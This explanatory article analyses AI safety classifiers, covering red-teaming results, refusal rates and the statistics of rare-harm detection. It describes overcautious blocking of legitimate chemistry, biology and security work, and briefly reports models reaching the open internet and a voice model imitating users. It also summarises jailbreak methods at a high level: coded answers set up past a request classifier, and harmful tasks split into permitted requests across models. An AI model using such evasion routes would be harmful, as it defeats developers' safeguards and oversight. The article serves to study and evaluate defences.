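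Some of these partial successes look weaker on inspection. In the highest-scoring reports, testers had often exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that earned points by including so much material. Another report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending the user up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this containment failure, because the classifier had flagged the answer correctly.

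The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, which was too much for any commercial product. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second system with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content, new thresholds and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. They tested it automatically with 5,681 jailbreak attempts, using methods kept out of the training data. An attempt succeeded if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answer, including two harmful ones. The success rate was 86% without classifiers and under 5% with them. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the later work, gives the second figure as 4.4%.

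The new system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. The increase was larger on questions about chemistry. Running the model with the system also took 23.7% more computing.

The two most quoted results of the first generation come from different systems. Human red-teamers spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype that refused 44% of traffic, while the system with few refusals was tested only with automated attacks. Sharma and colleagues narrowed this gap by replaying a sample of the red-teamers' prompts. A safety-trained model without classifiers gave a harmful answer to about 14% of them. Adding the request classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier too cut it to 0.5%. Classifiers built by the newer method did better still, and refused about 1.74% of traffic under rules that covered all four kinds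 of weapon. But the red-teamers had written those prompts to beat the prototype, and might have found others that beat the new system.

Anthropic then opened a guarded model to the public. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the demonstration would run from February 3 to 10, 2025. Attackers did better this time, and Anthropic counts one universal jailbreak from the challenge.

### Why the answer alone was not enough

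Sharma and colleagues had anticipated that a classifier reading only the answer could miss a harmful one written in code, so they trained the request classifier to block attempts to set up a code. The answer classifier therefore depended on the request classifier to prevent coded answers. If an attacker hid the setup well enough to pass the request classifier, the answer classifier had to judge the coded answer without the key.

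The second-generation exchange classifier reads the request and the answer together. Cunningham and colleagues found that it needed no special training, because their request classifiers already worked when given both. An arrangement hidden in the request was also often easier to recognise once the model had started to act on it.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs by having red-teamers try to get each system to answer eight forbidden questions. They counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Against a rebuilt version of the first-generation system, red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. Four of these drew answers to all eight questions, and took an average of 27 hours to find. Against the exchange classifier, red-teamers found two in 226,000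 queries, one of which drew answers to all eight and took 100 hours to find. The two systems protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, but Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the comparison much.

Cunningham and colleagues used GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, to measure how much worse a disguise makes an answer. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% without a disguise, 32.3% under one form of disguise and 49% under another. Each question has four options, so guessing would give about 25%. The first disguise left about 15% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second left about half. A novice following answers disguised the first way would do little better than guessing. The second disguise is more worrying, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers can find disguises that preserve still more of the model's ability.

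### Cutting the cost with a cascade

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the two classifiers it replaced because it used a larger model to read the answers. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this with a two-stage cascade. The first stage used about a third as much computing as the second and passed about 10% of traffic to it. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade cut computing by a factor of 5.4.

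Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the cascade, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone. They took less time to find each one, 33 hours on average. None of the five got the model to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would, so by that standard red-teamers found no universal jailbreak in the bounty programme.

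According to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's result was accurate for its participants, but it did not show that the cascade had no universal jailbreaks. The comparison of vulnerability rates also leaves out the jailbreaks the experts found.

### How the probe works

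Even after these savings, the first stage accounted for about 77% of the cascade's cost, because it ran on every exchange. The final system replaced it with a probe, which reuses numbers that the guarded model has already computed. After *t* tokens, the basic version of the probe estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful as

*p*(harmful | first *t* tokens) = σ(*W*ᵀψₜ + *b*)

Here ψₜ is a single list of the activations from all the model's layers at token *t*. *W* is a list of learned weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a learned constant. The sum in brackets, called the logit, is the log odds of harm, and σ converts it into a probability.

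Cunningham and colleagues use Google's open models to illustrate how much computation classifiers need. A probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

A probe this simple makes erratic judgements from one token to the next, and one stray high score would cut off a harmless answer. The researchers therefore averaged the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens during training:

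z̄ₜ = (1/16) × (sum of the logits at tokens *t* − 15 to *t*)

A high average requires consistent signs of harm across the window. In use, an exponential moving average replaced this windowed average. It gives recent tokens more weight and needs only one stored number.

They also changed the loss. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. An ordinary loss treats every token in the first answer as harmful and every token in the second as harmless, so for the shared opening it pushes the probe towards a probability of 50%. That is much too high for text that is harmless so far. Cunningham and colleagues weighted the penalty at each token by

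*w*ₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / (sum of exp(z̄ / τ) over all tokens in the answer)

With τ set to 1, as in the experiments, a token with a smoothed logit of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a logit of −3. The probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for giving the opening of a harmful answer a low score, as long as it gives a high score once the dangerous part begins. The same weighting heavily penalizes a high score in a harmless answer, which suits a system where one alarm ends the answer.

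Each change improved the probe, and the two together worked best. Thresholds were set for a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, about 1.4% of attacks then got past the probe, which nearly matched a separate classifier made from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often, a weakness that an average over general conversation would not show.

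In the final system, the probe scores everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two logits:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

If the probe returns a logit of 2 (a probability of 88%) and the classifier returns −1 (27%), the combined logit is 0.65, or about 66%. The system blocks the exchange if this score is above the threshold. The probe decides which exchanges the classifier reads, and it also carries slightly over half the weight in the final decision. Cunningham and colleagues found that the combination outperformed either detector alone, partly because the two made less similar mistakes than a pair of ordinary classifiers did.

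### Comparing the four systems

Cunningham and colleagues report these figures for the rebuilt first-generation system and the three that followed. The compute figures are relative to the rebuilt system's.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per thousand attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100% | 13 in 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
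| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The best-supported improvement is the reduction in compute. Anthropic reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The evidence on robustness is weaker. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. The rate of discovery for each system is based on so few vulnerabilities that one more would have doubled the final system's rate. Anthropic also designed and graded the tests.

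The refusal rates need some care too, since the papers give four for classifiers that readers might all call the first generation.

| First-generation system | Refusals | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype attacked by red-teamers | about 44% | Claude.ai traffic |
| Newer method, all four kinds of weapon | about 1.74% | Claude.ai traffic |
| Newer method, chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations |
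| Rebuilt for comparison with the second generation | 0.073% | First week in production |

The 0.38% and the 0.073% come from different classifiers with different thresholds. Sharma and colleagues allowed their chemical-weapons system up to 0.5 points of extra refusals on longer WildChat conversations and up to 5% on single questions. Cunningham and colleagues set the rebuilt system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and measured refusals on different traffic, from the first week after deployment. Much of the difference could come from the choice of threshold, so the lower figure doesn't show that the old design had become better at telling harmful from harmless.

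How much the second generation improved depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, which is correct against their rate of 0.38%. Compared with the rebuilt system, the drop is about 32%. The final system also refused more than either of the two designs that came between it and the rebuilt system. The 0.05% figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment, from December 2025 to January 2026, in which the system scored exchanges in Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without blocking them.

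### What other developers publish

The closest counterpart from Google is a study of classifiers that read requests. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed on Gemini. They suggest probes on the model's outputs as future work. Their results are still useful here because they break down errors by type of request, which Anthropic's summary figures do not. The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

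| Test requests | Error counted | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | Flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | Flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Plain requests for attacks | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations that gradually turn malicious | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Requests with publicly known jailbreaks | Missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests disguised by another model | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

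Neither detector is consistently better, and both flag harmless security questions far more often than ordinary coding. A security professional would get little warning of this from a single refusal rate on general traffic. The miss rates are poor compared with Anthropic's, but Kramár and colleagues chose a difficult domain, where attackers and defenders can make almost identical requests. They also set their thresholds to avoid disturbing ordinary users, weighting false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks (β = 10 in the detection cost function).

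Kramár and colleagues arrived at the same design as Anthropic because of cost. Their probe was more than 10,000 times cheaper to run than a language model. When the probe decided the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall error was lower than with either detector alone, although the error bars were wide. However, they say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

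OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of its 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. A system card is a document that a developer publishes about a model's risks and safeguards. A fast classifier first decides whether the content concerns a dangerous topic such as biology. If it does, a second classifier, which uses more compute, judges whether the content is harmful. At the time, Anthropic's first stage looked for jailbreak attempts instead. Filtering by topic is easier because the classifier need not recognise bad intent, but it also sends harmless content, such as biology homework, to the second stage. Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a probe that passes on anything it flags as related to cybersecurity.

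Meta, by contrast, has released the weights of its Llama Guard models, so anyone can test them. This allowed outside researchers, Liu and colleagues, to find the models' calibration errors. Outsiders can't make the same measurements on a classifier that a company keeps private.

Outsiders can still attack the complete product. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 could each be jailbroken for under $300. The test covers all of a model's safeguards together, so it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to classifiers. The result does support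 Anthropic's own account of its defences, and it comes from a tester that also ranks Anthropic's competitors.

### Anthropic's 2026 models

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the model's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% refusal rate, because a session can contain many requests and these safeguards cover more subjects, but Anthropic had clearly moved to a much stricter setting. It did so because the underlying model could do far more damage, especially in cybersecurity. The company sells the same model with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5, to approved organisations.

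Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the stricter setting a "safety margin". The classifiers are designed to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attack has to get well past the threshold before it reaches anything dangerous. In Anthropic's list of what the classifiers should stop, ransomware and other malware are always forbidden. Penetration testing and writing exploits are blocked because the classifier can't verify that the user has permission. Scanning public systems is less risky, but the margin still blocks a large share of it. Debugging and secure coding should pass, and blocking them is a mistake.

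Anthropic made these mistakes less harmful by sending flagged requests to a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. A user whose harmless question is flagged still gets an answer, though possibly a worse one. In the detection cost function, this lowers the cost of a false reject, which lowers β and makes a stricter threshold reasonable.

That difference can be large for people who work in the affected subjects. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged the filters almost certainly stricter than those on any other frontier model. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent testing affected by the safeguards. The same science test was used to measure how much performance attackers lose by disguising answers, but here the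 drop affects users with ordinary science questions. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself and 17.6% of those that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, for a combined 22.0%. These figures imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

A dispute over a bypass arose despite the wide margin. Anthropic says that government, private and internal testers spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government placed export controls on the model on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until July 1. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same things, and describes the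 behaviour as routine defensive work that fell within the margin. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests.

When Fable 5 launched, its classifier blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic accepted this so that it could release the model before the classifier was ready to make finer distinctions. Over the following weeks, staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. It says the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but doesn't give the rate of false accepts before and after the change. Without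 those rates, a reader can't tell how much of the reduction came from better discrimination and how much from a looser boundary.

Claude Fable 5.1 followed in September and Fable 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as having strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. The most detailed figures are for 5.1. According to Anthropic, its classifiers reached the maximum score on the company's test of harmful cyber requests. They blocked defensive work less often than Fable 5's classifiers had, but more often than those on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model with a narrower margin.

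Outside testers under contract to Anthropic also attacked Fable 5.1. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and extracted useful information on two of the dual-use questions. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

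Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks, one of which Anthropic judged on review to be permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, without telling the model what they were for. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, each time with a second, weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as much on their own, which would make the practical gain small. The classifiers did not misjudge any single request by the standard Anthropic set for them, but the testers put the harmful combination together partly in a model that the classifiers did not monitor.

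## What does an error rate mean when harmful outputs are rare?

Even the low refusal rates of current classifiers can produce many false rejections, because they apply to a very large number of harmless answers. Suppose 1 in 100,000 exchanges with a model is harmful, so ten million exchanges include 100 harmful ones. A classifier that blocks 95% of the harmful exchanges and 0.05% of the harmless ones would stop 95 harmful exchanges, miss 5, and wrongly block about 5,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of its blocks that are correct, would be about 1.9% (95 of 5,095).

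| | False-reject rate of 0.05% | False-reject rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges blocked | 95 | 95 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless exchanges blocked | about 5,000 | about 100,000 |
| Precision | 1.9% | 0.095% |

At a false-reject rate of 1%, only about one block in a thousand is correct. Bayes' theorem shows why:

odds that a block is correct = odds of harm beforehand × (share of harmful exchanges blocked / share of harmless exchanges blocked)

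Before the classifier scores an exchange, the odds that it is harmful are 1 to 99,999. With the lower false-reject rate, the classifier is 0.95 / 0.0005 = 1,900 times as likely to block a harmful exchange as a harmless one. A block is therefore strong evidence of harm, but it raises the odds to only about 1 to 53. Catching all 100 harmful exchanges would raise the precision to only 2%, while halving the false-reject rate would nearly double it, to 3.7%. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-reject rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, which is roughly the base rate.

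Computer security researchers faced this problem earlier, in intrusion detection. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office network that produced a million log entries a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. If a detector caught all 20 and falsely flagged 1 in 100,000 of the harmless entries, about two-thirds of its alarms would be genuine. If it falsely flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a detector's usefulness more than the detection rate does. The fallacy in the title is judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test and forgetting how rare the event is.

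Axelsson also asked how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate. Nobody had run that experiment in computer security, but studies of power stations, mills and ships suggested that most operators have stopped trusting a device by the time half of its alarms are false. An output classifier that blocks automatically doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't need anyone to trust the alarm, but each false alarm blocks a harmless output that a user should have received.

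### What a refusal rate on live traffic measures

A developer can count how many live answers a classifier blocks without knowing which were harmful. This count is an upper limit on false rejects, because every false reject is a blocked answer. When harmful answers are rare, the count is also close to the actual number of false rejects.

The same count contains almost no information about false accepts. In the worked example, a classifier that caught none of the 100 harmful exchanges would block about 5,000 exchanges, a refusal rate of 0.050%. One that caught all of them would block about 5,100, a rate of 0.051%. A program that blocked one answer in 2,000 at random would have almost the same refusal rate as a good classifier.

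Reading the blocked answers would show how many were harmful, but the five harmful answers the classifier missed are among the 9,994,905 that passed. A reviewer who read 100,000 of those at random would have about a 5% chance of finding one. Although 99.99995% of the passed answers are harmless, that is not reassuring, because 99.999% would be harmless without a classifier. Developers therefore have to estimate false accepts from staged attacks, so a safeguard report usually takes its two error rates from unrelated sets of data.

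### Blocking and flagging

A classifier with low precision can still be worth using. With the 0.05% false-reject rate, the developer blocks about 53 harmless answers for each harmful one. By the detection cost function, that is better than no classifier if letting a harmful answer through is more than about 53 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. With the 1% rate, the break-even ratio is about 1,050. A developer might accept either ratio to block help with biological weapons, but wouldn't accept them to block rude language.

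A classifier that flags exchanges for a closer look can raise far more false alarms than one that blocks them. Out of ten million exchanges, the probe in Anthropic's second-generation system would send about 550,000 to a second classifier. If the probe blocked all of them, the product would be close to unusable, but the complete system blocks only about 5,000. The second classifier's task is also easier because harmful exchanges are less rare among those it receives. If the probe flags all 100 harmful exchanges, they make up about 1 in 5,500 of the exchanges it sends on, instead of 1 in 100,000.

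A broad first pass can work even for extremely rare events if the next stage of review is also automated. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a 2026 search for cases in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet. The company flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for closer review, then used its own models and tools for inspecting their internals to work out what had happened.

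Human reviewers can't read that many flags. At two minutes each, 5,095 flags take about 170 hours, and 100,000 take over 3,300. Human review is therefore workable at a 1% false-alarm rate only if something sorts the flags first. Researchers in intrusion detection faced the same choice between acting on every alarm, which is expensive, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector pointless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise.

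### Anthropic's self-assessment

In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, Zhang, Xia and colleagues describe a method for sorting flags in which Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. The system adds a short instruction, and Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the type of harm, and whether it refused, along with a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. The model still has its intermediate calculations for the conversation in memory, so it doesn't need to process the text again. According to an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), the assessment adds under 2% in computing, and users don't see the exchange.

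At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. 凤凰网 reports that in a test of four model sizes, the share caught at the same false-positive rate rose with size, from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest.

These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, which makes mistakes of its own. Suppose the stronger classifier catches 80% of the truly harmful conversations, and self-assessment flags 78% of those. Self-assessment then catches between 62% and 82% of all the harm, depending on how much it catches of what the stronger classifier missed, which the published figures don't include. When harm is rare, many of the stronger classifier's flags may also be false alarms, so the two could sometimes agree because both are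 wrong. The comparison may also make self-assessment look worse than it is, because a correct flag counts as a false positive if the stronger classifier missed the harm. Zhang and colleagues say that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found.

Precision depends on how common misuse is. Self-assessment is meant to flag any potential violation of Anthropic's usage policy, and such violations should be much more common than help with weapons. If 1 conversation in 100 is harmful, catching 78% of them at a 1% false-positive rate gives a precision of 44%. Precision falls to 7% if 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and to under 0.1% if 1 in 100,000 is.

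Harm is spread unevenly across customers, however. If half of one customer's conversations are harmful, the same error rates give a precision of about 99% for that customer. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic groups flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several serious flags in a day to its safety team. One review found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Grouping works less well for a toxicology laboratory, whose harmless conversations could also raise repeated flags, so a person still has to tell the two kinds of customer apart.

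Anthropic uses self-assessment for review, not blocking. When its researchers used it to block in real time, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because a block shows attackers which message to reword. A silent flag doesn't reveal this, but like any later review, it comes too late for containment.

### Who bears the false rejects

A low average refusal rate can hide a high one for a small group. Suppose chemists account for 0.5% of the ten million exchanges, or 50,000, and receive all 5,000 false rejects. The overall rate is still 0.05%, but the chemists lose one harmless answer in ten. In general, a group's refusal rate can be as high as the overall rate divided by the group's share of traffic.

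Real false rejects cluster around the subjects a classifier guards, though less tightly than that. When Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons classifier, refusals rose more on chemistry questions than on average traffic. One reason may be that the forbidden topics include purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. Industrial chemists routinely do both with ordinary chemicals, so their harmless questions look more like the forbidden examples than a student's do. Google's probe for cyberattacks similarly flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary coding requests.

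A false-reject rate measured against a classifier's rules leaves out harmless requests that the rules cover. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026, the change mainly helped clinicians and people asking about lab results, symptoms or coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and the company said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. If a vaccine researcher's harmless question goes to the weaker model, it doesn't count as a false reject, because Anthropic's rules cover dual-use work.

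False rejects are more likely to interrupt longer tasks. If an agent makes 200 calls to a model and each has an independent 0.05% chance of a false reject, the chance of at least one is about 10%. At 1% per call, it is about 87%. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that users complained of harmless requests setting off the safeguards and of some sessions stopping partway through a task, but doesn't say how often this happened.

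In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026), writing for Cisco's security research group Talos, argues that security analysts lose time whenever a model refuses to unpack malware or explain a working exploit. The main example is the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, and switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the response. Bianco doesn't say whether the refusal came from the model's training or from a classifier, and one incident doesn't establish a rate. Still, a false reject during a live attack clearly does more harm than one in an idle chat, and an average refusal rate counts them equally. Bianco adds that attackers can choose a less restricted open-weight model from the start. If that model is good enough for the attack, blocking a request prevents less harm than the developer assumes.

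On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the benchmarking firm's Safety Index, an outside test that measures both kinds of error on related questions. The index draws on five evaluations, including one that tests whether refusals survive common adversarial techniques. It combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests of the same type that it answers, so a model can't get the top score by refusing everything. The score gives more weight to refusals, which amounts to a β below 1 in the detection cost function. When harm is rare, that implies an enormous penalty for each false accept. This weighting may be reasonable for the harms covered, which the firm limited to those that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It is a poor guide to dual-use work, where most of the professionals' complaints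 arise.

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' interfaces, with whatever safeguards run there, and open-weight models on local machines without safety classifiers. A gap between a proprietary model and an open one may therefore come from the safeguards. To help identify the cause, the firm distinguishes refusals by the model from refusals by the interface. This helps customers whose harmless answers keep getting blocked, because a developer can relax a classifier for one customer without retraining the model.

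Anthropic's access programmes loosen safeguards for selected professionals. Members of its Project Glasswing can use the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 for defensive security work. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives life scientists access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. If verification works, harmful requests are rarer among members than among the public, and a false reject harms a working scientist more than a casual user. Both differences raise β in the cost formula, which justifies a more permissive threshold. But the programmes can't help people who need the same answers and don't qualify, and the safety of the looser threshold depends on the vetting.

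Anthropic has some accidental evidence on what happens when a group works without filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company later had Claude Sonnet 5 check the contractors' messages for harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse. The check could have missed misuse, because a classifier chose what people read. Anthropic also acknowledged that, before April 2026, someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of its vendors.

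## What does a near-perfect test score prove?

Live traffic reveals little about false accepts, so developers estimate them with tests, some of which end in a perfect score. One example comes from GPT-4o, a generative model that can speak. During testing, it occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an output classifier that checks the audio as the model generates it and stops the output if the speaker doesn't match the approved voice.

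| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

Recall is the share of wrong voices that the classifier caught, so a recall of 1.0 means it missed none. OpenAI said the classifier caught 100% of "meaningful deviations" and called the remaining risk minimal. The test samples included other approved voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and assorted human speech. OpenAI didn't publish the number of samples, define "meaningful", or say whether anyone had tried to get a wrong voice past the classifier.

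The precision figures are also hard to interpret without knowing how common wrong voices were in the test. A precision of 0.96 means one false alarm for every 24 correct alarms. If half the test conversations contained a wrong voice, the classifier cut off about 4% of the normal ones. OpenAI acknowledged that it disconnected more conversations than necessary in languages other than English. The company also had anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the model's safeguards in general.

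These figures are from an earlier generation of voice models. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) covers the next generation, whose safeguards check both sides of the conversation as it unfolds and can interrupt the model or end the call. However, OpenAI gives no precision or recall for a voice-matching classifier. Red-teamers tested voice cloning and impersonation with the system-level safeguards off, and OpenAI found the model compliant by default. This is evidence about the model's behaviour, not about how well a classifier would catch a lapse.

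OpenAI doesn't give the size of its GPT-Live tests either, but one result gives some indication. On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 and its predecessor 0.88, a drop that OpenAI calls statistically insignificant. By the usual 5% standard, a drop that large would have been significant with several thousand prompts, which suggests that the test used at most a few hundred.

### How many trials a claim needs

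Biometric testers use the rule of three to work out what a perfect score proves. Suppose a detector misses a share *p* of all forgeries. The chance that it misses none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Iyer (2015), in *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, finds the approximation satisfactory for about 30 or more trials. If OpenAI tested its voice classifier on 30 wrong voices, a perfect score would be compatible with a miss rate of almost 10%. With 300 voices, the limit would be about 1%, and with 3,000 it would be about 0.1%.

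To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million, a tester therefore needs three million independent trials without a failure. For 99.9% confidence, the tester needs 6.9 million. If one failure occurs, 95% confidence requires about 4.7 million trials. At the pace of the red-teaming on Anthropic's final system, three million attempts would take one person about 26,000 hours, or 13 years of full-time work.

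The detector must also be much more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. A detector with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in a million would get through three million trials without a failure only 5% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, its true failure rate would have to be about 1 in 28 million.

A perfect score gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. To estimate the rate, a tester needs failures to count. Under the rule of 30, from *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, an overview by Doddington, Przybocki and colleagues, a tester who sees at least 30 errors can be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed one. For example, 30 errors in 3,000 trials give an observed rate of 1% and a likely range of 0.7% to 1.3%. The rule works because a count of 30 random errors has a standard deviation of about √30, or 5.5, and falls within 1.645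 standard deviations of its average 90% of the time. That is a margin of 9 errors, or 30% of 30.

Measuring a failure rate of one in a million this precisely would take about 30 million trials. Iyer warns against testing until the thirtieth error occurs, because the tester can't know beforehand how many trials that will take. The better way is to choose the number of trials based on the system's target error rate.

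Biometric testers can generate many trials easily, as red-teamers cannot, by comparing every person's sample with everyone else's. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2021) sets out the tests this industry group uses to certify fingerprint readers and similar devices. With 245 people, a laboratory gets 29,890 different pairs, enough for the rule of three to support a false-accept rate of 1 in 10,000. About 2,450 people would give three million pairs.

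But these pairs test only ordinary impostors, and the FIDO Alliance warns that the resulting rate gives no information about a dedicated attack. Its 2021 rules allowed a certified device to accept at most 1 in 10,000 ordinary impostors, but up to 7% of forgeries at the higher certification level and 15% at the lower.

### One vulnerability against thirteen

Anthropic's red-teaming produced far fewer than 30 successes. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the rebuilt first-generation system and one in 198,000 attempts on the final system. The rate per attempt fell by a factor of 3.7, which looks like a large improvement.

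If vulnerabilities turned up independently at a constant rate, their number would follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. For a count of one, the lower end of the 95% interval is 0.025, the average count at which testers would find one or more only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is 5.57, the average count at which they would find one or none only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by 198 gives the interval per thousand attempts. The table shows intervals calculated the same way for all four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested.

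| System | Vulnerabilities and attempts | Per thousand attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 13 in 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
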